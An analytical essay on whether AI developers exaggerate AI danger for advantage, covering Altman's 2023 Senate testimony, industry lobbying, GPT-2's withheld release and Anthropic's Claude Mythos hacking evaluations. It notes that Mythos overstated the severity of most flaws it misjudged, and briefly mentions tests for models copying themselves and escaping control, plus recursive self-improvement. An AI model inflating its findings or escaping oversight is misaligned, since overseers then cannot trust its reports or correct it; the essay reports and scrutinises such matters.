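On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his own industry. Philip Morris had also asked for regulation, but only after it was widely known that cigarettes kill, whereas Altman was warning mainly about systems that nobody had built yet. Two weeks later he and the heads of two rival developers signed a statement about the risk of human extinction. Critics accused them of spreading fear to get rules that would keep competitors out.

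### What Altman and the signatories asked for

Altman wanted a new agency to license the most capable AI systems and to withdraw the licence from any developer that broke safety standards, according to Hendrix's (2023) record of the hearing, *Transcript*. A model would have to pass tests before release, such as one for whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results.

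A senator asked Altman which models should need a licence. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power that went into a model, but he would prefer a list of dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He favoured lighter rules for models made by start-ups, by researchers and by open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to fall mostly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI.

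Altman was less forthcoming about the danger itself. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman replied by talking about jobs. Another witness, the retired psychology professor Gary Marcus, then remarked that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman said it was that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world", without mentioning extinction. If he had been trying to frighten the senators, he would probably have mentioned it.

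On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a blunter written warning. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

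About 20 of the 50 people at the top of the list worked for technology companies. Most of the others were academics, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the climate scientist Alan Robock and the law professor Laurence Tribe. Some AI academics also advise companies or own shares in them, but a climate scientist has no AI model to sell, so the companies' interests cannot explain the whole list.

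The sentence gives no probability or date. People who put the risk of extinction at 1% or at 50% could all have signed it. It is more a claim about priorities than about likelihood, which makes it equally hard to call inflated and to check.

Altman had used much starker words before OpenAI existed. In June 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he told an audience that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", though he expected people to build some excellent businesses before that happened. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, also reported that Altman would have committed perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research if he had been President Obama. Earlier that year, Altman had called on his blog for governments to regulate superhuman AI and said the United States would need a new agency to do it.

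His request to Congress therefore did not begin as a plan to protect ChatGPT. But he wrote in the same blog post that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", which helps his critics. A founder who believes this and counts his own company among the good guys can sincerely want rules that favour it.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The best-known version of the charge borrows an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) used the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they had no legal competition on Sundays. Politicians could please both groups with one law while citing only the Baptists' reasons.

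In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He describes the Baptists as people who truly believe that AI threatens humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" safe from start-ups and open-source rivals. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to restrain the largest banks. He says it left them larger than before.

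Andreessen also explains developers who sound sincere by quoting John von Neumann's remark about J. Robert Oppenheimer, that some people confess guilt "to claim credit for the sin". Such a confession signals that the technology is powerful, though the developer may be seeking admiration more than sales.

Andreessen concedes that bootleggers can use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right". He argues separately that AI will not kill anyone because it is not alive and has no goals.

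Yandle offers a way to test the charge, but Andreessen does not use it. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, written 16 years after the original article, stresses that bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They liked a ban on Sunday sales but would not have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, because they would have lost customers. Typical signs of their influence are exemptions for existing products and stricter standards for newcomers. A 1977 law, for instance, pleased producers of dirty coal by making every new coal-fired power station install expensive equipment for cleaning its smoke, even if it burned clean coal.

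By that standard, Altman's proposal was mixed. It placed the heaviest burden on OpenAI and its largest rivals and spared small companies, which is the reverse of what a bootlegger would want. But Altman also told the senators that the models of 2023 did not need licences. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 without one, while a start-up that later caught up with the leaders would have needed permission to go further. OpenAI would also have needed permission for its own next model, though, and Philip Morris faced no comparable requirement for Marlboro.

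Others made the accusation more directly. Andrew Ng, who had founded Google's AI research team and taught Altman at Stanford, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with open-source software, according to Business Insider. Ng said in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that licences and reporting duties would "pull up the ladder" behind the existing firms. An AI researcher writing in The Conversation quoted Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI and himself a signatory of the extinction statement, calling licences "a kinda moat", meaning a barrier to competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture.

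These critics also had commercial interests. Meta gave away its models, so a licensing system that discouraged open release would have hurt it more than OpenAI. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate* (Confino, 2023) notes that Andreessen sat on Meta's board. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, declined to say which big companies he meant. Ng invests in AI start-ups. A reader who discounts Altman's warning because of his position should discount these critics' reassurance for the same reason.

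Besides questioning motives, Ng tried to estimate the danger. He put the chance that a leading AI system would pursue a goal that involved wiping out humanity at less than 0.1%, the chance that other AI systems would fail to stop it at less than 1%, and the chance that it would gain the means to kill everyone at less than 1%. Multiplied together, these limits give one in ten million over a century. Ng calls the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable. Making each guess ten times higher would raise the result a thousandfold, to one in 10,000, which is still far below Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%. Because informed people differ by a factor of a million, there is no agreed range of expert opinion against which to call either estimate inflated.

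### The charge of distraction

Other critics thought the companies wanted to avoid regulation. In an essay for Undark, the law professor Ryan Calo argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. Fixing those harms would cost companies a lot, whereas a remote catastrophe might prompt only a few workshops and research grants. Calo added that "doomsaying is great marketing", though he knew many of the signatories and thought most of them sincere. Critics had made similar complaints about an earlier open letter calling for a pause in AI development, according to New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*.

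Andreessen says the companies wanted burdensome rules and Calo says they wanted vague ones, so they cannot both be right. Altman's proposal fits Calo's account badly, because an agency that can shut down a company's main product is a much stronger measure than a workshop. His warnings also did not crowd out other subjects at the hearing. Senators asked him about election disinformation, the survival of local newspapers, privacy and whether AI works in languages other than English. One hearing is a small sample, but Congress was clearly still concerned with AI's present effects.

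### Which leaders spread the alarm

If fear of AI served the industry, we would expect most of its leaders to have encouraged it. In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely checked this by collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. Elon Musk was the only current head among them who had said outright that AI might end humanity. Several others had dismissed the idea.

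| Leader | Company | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, 2023 | Microsoft | "Not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with general, human-level abilities |
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2016 | Meta | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid |
| Jeff Bezos, 2018 | Amazon | The idea of an AI overlord is "overhyped" |
| Jensen Huang, 2023 | Nvidia | AI is "no different than how microwaves work" |

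Some leaders were harder to classify. Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but avoided the question of extinction. Sundar Pichai of Google said on television that people might at some point lose control of the technology. By 2024 Zuckerberg had moved from ridicule to saying that nothing built in the next year would come close to posing such a risk. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement even though Nadella was unworried.

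Lovely's survey is good evidence against the claim that the technology industry as a whole promotes fear. It is weaker evidence against Andreessen's claim, which concerns only companies that would gain from licences. Nvidia would lose chip sales if governments limited who could train large models. Meta wanted to keep releasing its models openly. Both had good commercial reasons to sound calm, so their calm fits Andreessen's theory as well as it fits Lovely's.

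Microsoft and Amazon are better tests, because Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Amazon billions in Anthropic, and both developers might have gained from a licence. Neither Nadella nor Bezos joined in the warnings. Zuckerberg's private behaviour also counts against the idea that fear is good for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, Zuckerberg did not want legislators to think that companies like Facebook might do the world harm, so in 2014 he invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings.

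One reply to Lovely is that fear helps only start-ups, which need to convince investors and engineers that a small company might change the world. An established firm can drop the subject once it has customers. Altman's record fits this pattern. In November 2023 he said he did not think humanity would go extinct, and in September 2024 he published an essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" whose only specific drawback was disruption to the labour market. Amodei also sounded more optimistic as Anthropic grew. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on the good that AI could do, partly to correct his reputation as a pessimist.

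The timing does not prove the point, because OpenAI still needed investors. It raised $6.6 billion within weeks of Altman's cheerful essay, so by then it could attract money without talking about extinction. Lovely himself attributes the change to pressure on growing companies from investors, lawyers and the threat of regulation, and he allows that some leaders may have changed their minds. The start-up theory also doesn't easily explain why Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg signed the statement, since they worked for Google and did not need to frighten anyone into financing them.

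### OpenAI's requests and its lobbying

A company that seeks regulatory capture would be expected to lobby for binding rules once someone proposes them. OpenAI mostly did the opposite. In 2022 it sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system under the European Union's planned AI Act. In May 2023, a week after asking Congress for licences, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

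The clearest test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue developers whose models caused a catastrophe. The bill did not require licences, but like Altman's proposal it applied to the largest models and did not affect most start-ups. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. The governor vetoed it that September.

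That objection would be consistent with wanting a federal licence, but by May 2025 Altman had stopped asking for one. Fortune (2025) reported that in his first Senate testimony in two years, he urged lawmakers not to let ill-considered regulation slow American AI. He also agreed with Senator Ted Cruz that requiring approval before release, on the European model, would be disastrous. The senators were friendly, so a company that still wanted regulation to keep out competitors could have asked them for it.

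OpenAI had meanwhile asked the White House for federal pre-emption, a national policy that overrides state laws. Without strict national rules, pre-emption makes compliance easier for every developer, including the newest, so it protects nobody from competition. OpenAI's conduct looks like that of an ordinary company that would rather not be regulated. It does not fit an attempt to keep out competitors through licences, or the degree of concern that Altman expressed in 2023.

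OpenAI did not oppose all regulation. It asked California to treat companies that already followed federal or European rules as compliant, and it spoke in favour of New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 after negotiating a milder version. The RAISE Act and California's SB 53, passed three months earlier, mainly require large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, much of which OpenAI already did voluntarily.

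### Anthropic's support for regulation

Anthropic's record is closer to its warnings. It first asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047, in particular by dropping a planned state agency and penalties that would apply before any harm occurred. Opposing the agency would be strange for a company seeking regulatory capture, since a regulated firm can hope to influence its regulator. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright and opposed a proposal in Congress to block state regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that proposal.

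David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and a technology investor, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 gives the accusation some support. Anthropic already published a safety policy of the kind the law requires, so it had to change little to comply, while a rival without one would have had to do more. This advantage is a small protection rent, in Tilly's sense. But the law's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it could not keep start-ups out, and the rivals it did affect were rich enough to comply easily.

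Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year ban on state rules fits sincere concern better, because the company stood to gain as much as anyone from the ban. Its opposition also annoyed an administration that could award or withhold government contracts. But this doesn't prove sincerity, because a company might accept those drawbacks to build a reputation for responsibility, which helps it sell to cautious businesses.

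### Microsoft, Google and Meta

Microsoft comes closer to the bootlegger's role than OpenAI does. In May 2023 it published a plan for regulating AI that included licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that run them. Microsoft owned many such data centres. Lovely found that its chief executive was not worried about human-level AI. Wanting licences for a danger one does not fear fits Andreessen's theory, although Microsoft's plan also listed more ordinary reasons for oversight, such as the safety of power grids and other critical systems.

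Hassabis and Legg of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement, but Google opposed SB 1047 and later asked for federal pre-emption. This makes sense if the two men were worried and Google's lobbyists were protecting its business, but it is hard to reconcile with a coordinated plan to turn fear into regulation.

Meta was the most consistent company. Its leaders played down the danger, and it opposed SB 1047. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed. Meta's reassurances served its interests throughout, so they are weak evidence, just as a protection seller's warnings are.

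### Money in the 2026 elections

Before the November 2026 elections, the companies and their executives began to spend heavily on politics. The campaign group Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. OpenAI said it had not contributed as a company. The group wanted light national rules in place of state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own campaign groups to support state candidates friendly to the industry.

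On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. Donations are better evidence of what a company wants than testimony, because they cost money and the recipients' positions are public, and Anthropic spent this money to make regulation of its own product more likely. Leading the Future, which wants to keep regulation light, began with at least five times as much, partly from the firm whose co-founder had warned that big companies were trying to write the rules.

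## Two AI models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

AI companies gave up little by asking for licences and signing a statement about extinction. Withholding a finished model is a bigger sacrifice, so it should be better evidence that a company believes its own warning. OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse, and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 for the same reason. Dario Amodei was involved both times, first as a senior researcher at OpenAI and then as head of Anthropic. But calling a model too dangerous to release is also a strong signal that it is capable, and by 2026 Anthropic had a remedy to sell.

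### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

GPT-2 continued any text a user gave it, often for several convincing paragraphs. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It therefore published only a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 1.5 billion in the full model. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers could probably reproduce its work.

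OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, one with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own model in August, as large as the full one. They said it took about $50,000 of computing.

OpenAI used the nine months to study misuse with outside researchers. Its follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019), confirmed that GPT-2 could do some of what OpenAI had feared. Readers found the model's text fairly credible, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it on a serious scale. The delay cannot fully explain this, because no known wave of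 GPT-2 propaganda followed the full release either. Altman later said the fears had been misplaced.

In February 2019, OpenAI had neither a commercial product nor a remedy to sell, and it did not start selling access to its models until June 2020. But it did need investors. It set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. A reputation for building alarmingly good models may have helped, though the published research alone would have shown investors what GPT-2 could do.

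OpenAI's fear about GPT-2 turned out to be wrong, but it was not inflated. OpenAI said that misuse was possible and that it was unsure about its decision to withhold the model, which was a fair reading of the evidence in early 2019. Its mistake was to assume that people who could misuse the model would soon want to.

### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

Anthropic made a much stronger claim about Mythos. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 7 April 2026) called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". According to Quartz (2026), the company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic had not built it specially for hacking, but a model that understands complex programs well enough to improve them can also find their weaknesses.

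Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing*, its announcement of the programme for using the model, that Mythos had already found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic would not release the model to the public. It gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and seven other launch partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything comparable.

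Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. It also promised participants up to $100 million in free credits, and $4 million in donations to groups that work on the security of open-source software. Glasswing therefore probably brought in little money at first, but it introduced Mythos to some of the world's largest software buyers.

### The bomb and the bomb shelter

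Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb and then selling people a bomb shelter. Soon afterwards OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted who could use it, so the company either shared some of Anthropic's fear or found the same marketing useful.

His comparison describes a combined seller, and it is accurate in one respect, since Anthropic announced a danger its own model created and offered the same model as the defence. But the comparison, like the charge of racketeering, assumes that the danger is real.

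The comparison fits less well on the question of who made the danger. The partners or their suppliers had already put the flaws in the software, and Anthropic provided a cheap way to find them. While Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, outsiders could not use the model against anyone unless they stole it or a partner misused it. Anthropic based its case for urgency on other companies. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. To that extent Anthropic was a protection seller, warning its customers about what others would soon do.

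Anthropic was also preparing to sell such models more widely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, says that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse, and that Anthropic looked forward to a general release once it had developed them. The update also promotes Claude Security, a product that uses Anthropic's public models to scan customers' code for flaws. Customers who believed the warning about Mythos had a reason to buy Claude Security.

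### What the British government found

The AI Security Institute, a British government body with no model to sell, tested Mythos in April. Its write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reports two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025.

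In the second test, an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network, which the Institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate, since three successes would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The three successes do show that the model can do it, and an attacker who can easily retry does not need a high success rate.

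The conditions also favoured the attacker. The simulated network had no staff defending it and lacked common defensive software, and Mythos was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but the Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

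Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version took over the company network in six of ten attempts. The rise from three to six could be luck. The newer version also solved a second simulation, of industrial equipment, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

In November 2025, the Institute estimated that AI systems' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos substantially exceeded even the faster trend, but so did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic was therefore right that rivals would catch up, and at least one was already close.

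### 271 flaws in Firefox

Software makers could check a different part of the claim, that Mythos finds flaws people have missed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the most striking result. In April it announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that a single new version of Firefox fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos. An earlier scan with Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who later became one of Anthropic's critics, called 271 "an extraordinary number" (Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*).

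Two weeks later, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rated 180 of the flaws as high in severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. It does not mean that an attacker could take over the browser, because Firefox has several layers of defence and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Mozilla does not generally build an attack to see whether one would work.

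The jump from 22 to 271 also overstates how much better Mythos was than the model before it. After the first scan, Mozilla built an automated system that directs an AI model to particular files, requires a working test to prove each flaw and discards duplicates. Engineers developed the system with Opus 4.6, which found many more flaws that way, and then switched to Mythos. Mozilla credits both the better models and its improved methods. On the other hand, Mythos had a harder task because Mozilla had already removed some of the flaws after the earlier scans. Separating these effects would require testing both models on the same code with the same system.

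Mozilla worked with Anthropic, so it is not a neutral source, but its claim is unusually easy to check. Firefox's code is public, and Mozilla released 12 of the bug reports months earlier than it normally would so that other programmers could judge them. Some described mistakes that testing had missed for 15 or 20 years.

Mozilla also said an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen. On this evidence, Mythos made expert work easier to obtain but did not invent new ways to attack software. Easier access to expert work may be dangerous enough, because a shortage of experts had helped limit attackers.

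### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg got a much less dramatic result. He leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and games consoles. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed the contract but never got access. Someone else eventually ran the model on curl and sent him the report.

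Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* and its accompanying posts that the report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, Stenberg's team agreed with one of them and rated it low in severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos "was primarily marketing".

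Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, including some for about a dozen vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was more than slightly better. He conceded that the earlier tools had already found the easy bugs and that curl was only one program. Curl is also exceptionally well tested, so it is a poor guide to the average company's software.

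Yet Stenberg thought the danger was real. He wrote that all modern AI models were good at finding security flaws and that anyone with time to experiment could now find them. By late May his project was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and most were detailed and competent. He was working so much that his wife had become worried.

His criticism is therefore more about the product than the danger. If many models could already find such flaws, the threat was nearer than Anthropic's announcement implied, and withholding one model did less to delay it. Schneier made the same distinction in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He welcomed the discovery of so many vulnerabilities but called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding them. The British tests contradict him on network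 attacks, but they did not measure how well models find flaws in source code.

### The missing error rate

A scanner that reports thousands of flaws is useful only if most of them are real. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, complained in The Observer in April that Anthropic had not given a false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that are not real) or compared Mythos with existing automated tools. Khlaaf added that withholding the model suited Anthropic's image as the company that puts safety first, because it could present the lack of independent evaluation as a public service.

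*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, looked for the evidence in the model's 244-page system card, the technical document that a developer publishes with a new model. The card's cybersecurity section contained no count of zero-days, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate. The claim of "thousands" appeared only in the launch announcements.

Others went further. Newport wrote in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims about their own models. The AI Now Institute records that Khlaaf told the BBC there were "a lot of cracks" in the story of an all-powerful model. The philosopher Shannon Vallor and the linguist Emily Bender also criticised the companies' talk of danger in the same BBC article, *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (April 2026).

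Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for some of the secrecy. By convention, researchers who find a software flaw wait 90 days before describing it publicly, so that the developer can fix it first. McAfee had a similar excuse when he refused to give reporters a sample of the Michelangelo virus. But the 90-day convention covers the details of individual flaws, and publishing an error rate would not have helped attackers.

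Anthropic published figures on 22 May. Mythos had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be as serious as Mythos had rated them. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 to estimate that Mythos had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

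That estimate is sound only if the unchecked reports are as good as the checked ones. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the software security vendor Echo doubted this because the reports Anthropic sent for review were probably not a random sample. If reviewers began with the most convincing reports, the rate for the rest would be lower. Security vendors' estimates of infections and losses often had the same weakness, although here the reviewed share was large and Anthropic disclosed its size.

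Echo also compared severity ratings for 27 flaws that had received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

| Severity | Rated by Mythos | Rated by outside reviewers and maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Mythos and the reviewers disagreed about 14 of the 27, and Mythos overstated the severity in 13 of those cases. It rated one flaw as critical, but the program's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal password to use it. Such conditions are hard to see in the code alone. Still, nearly all the errors were overstatements, so a company that repeated the model's ratings would exaggerate the severity without intending to.

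### Ninety-one per cent or eleven

The number of "real" reports also depends on what counts as real. In November Anthropic sent curl the results of a new scanning service for open-source projects, without saying which model had produced them. Anthropic claimed 45 vulnerabilities and rated 44 of them low in severity. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reported that his team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the weakness it described.

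Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real fault, which is close to the rate Anthropic had published in May. Only 11% identified a security vulnerability. Stenberg called the reports high in quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". His team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the 11% figure somewhat. Even so, a reader who saw only the 91% figure would think the danger to curl's users was much greater than curl's maintainers did.

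There is less outside evidence on whether Mythos can turn a flaw into a working attack. In a test reported by Help Net Security, Anthropic gave its models 50 known flaws in part of Firefox and five attempts at each. Mythos produced a working attack in 181 of the 250 attempts, and Opus 4.6 in two. The difference counts against Newport's suggestion that Mythos might be little more than a retuned Opus 4.6. But Anthropic designed and ran the test itself, with the browser's other defences removed, and nobody has repeated it independently.

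In *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in June that tests of Mythos had found weaknesses in classified American systems. That suggests the government saw for itself what the model could do, but some of the evidence is secret, so the public cannot judge how serious those weaknesses were.

### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

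Anthropic justified Glasswing as a head start for defenders, who would repair flaws before attackers could find them. By 22 May, maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributed the low number partly to how early it was and partly to a shortage of people, and said some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, was much more critical. VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records in November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded just 15 more fixes. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. VulnCheck asked how Anthropic could still claim that 94.2% were real. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds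 Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) brought the figure of 217 to a wider audience.

Maintainers cannot repair flaws that nobody has told them about, so dividing 217 by 37,966 to get a repair rate of about 0.6% is misleading. Anthropic (2026) said on its dashboard that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of 629 repairs. That is a rate of 12%, which still leaves seven of every eight disclosed flaws without a known repair. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures and found that part of VulnCheck's criticism holds and part rests on a misreading. Cornelißen also notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. Repairs that Microsoft or Cisco quietly makes to its own software do not appear in Anthropic's records.

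VulnCheck found evidence of attackers using only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. As with the year 2000 bug, this could mean either that the danger was small or that defenders acted in time. But the slow repairs show that defenders gained less from the head start than the number of discoveries suggests.

### From fifty partners to the general public

Anthropic quickly widened access to Mythos. On 2 June it announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It repeated that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

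Before the end of that month it had released a version to the public. ForkLog's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the two new models shared a foundation. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 lacked some safety restrictions and went only to selected partners. The public waited less than three months for a model of this class, compared with nine for the full GPT-2.

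The two releases were different in kind, although the speed invites the suspicion that the warning was a sales campaign. In November 2019 OpenAI published the whole of GPT-2, and nobody could recall it afterwards. Anthropic kept Fable 5 on its own servers and blocked or limited its performance in risky areas such as hacking. How well that works depends on the safeguards, and outsiders had good reason to want them tested because Anthropic had just called them undeveloped.

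The American government then issued an export control order that suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a notice from Anthropic. The company later restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations with the government's approval. If Anthropic's own warnings contributed to the order, they helped make its two newest products unavailable for a time. A protection seller such as McAfee did not run a similar risk, because no government would have banned his antivirus program for being too powerful.

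Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets out the current terms. Security teams and life scientists can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes, and the public can use Fable 5.2. Mythos now costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% less than in April. Claude Security, which first ran on Anthropic's public models, now runs on Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic sells one model in two forms, as a general assistant and as a defence against what such models can do. Medical Manager also charged customers for protection from a fault in its own product, but it could have removed that fault with a free patch. Anthropic cannot remove the danger by giving Mythos away, because every new user is also a possible attacker. Restricting the model protects the public but also makes access more valuable to those who have it. The price cut suggests that Anthropic was not keeping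 Mythos scarce simply to charge more, although competition from OpenAI would have pushed the price down anyway.

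## Warnings and restraint as AI companies prepared to sell shares in 2026

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos covered a single model. In the second half of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for restraint across the industry while both companies prepared to sell shares to the public. Critics found the timing suspicious. But the share sale also led Anthropic to put its warnings in a legal document, and that autumn outside evaluators compared one of Anthropic's claims with the company's internal data.

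### From the June report to the November delay

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic said this had not happened and was not inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*. Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development of the most advanced AI, as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

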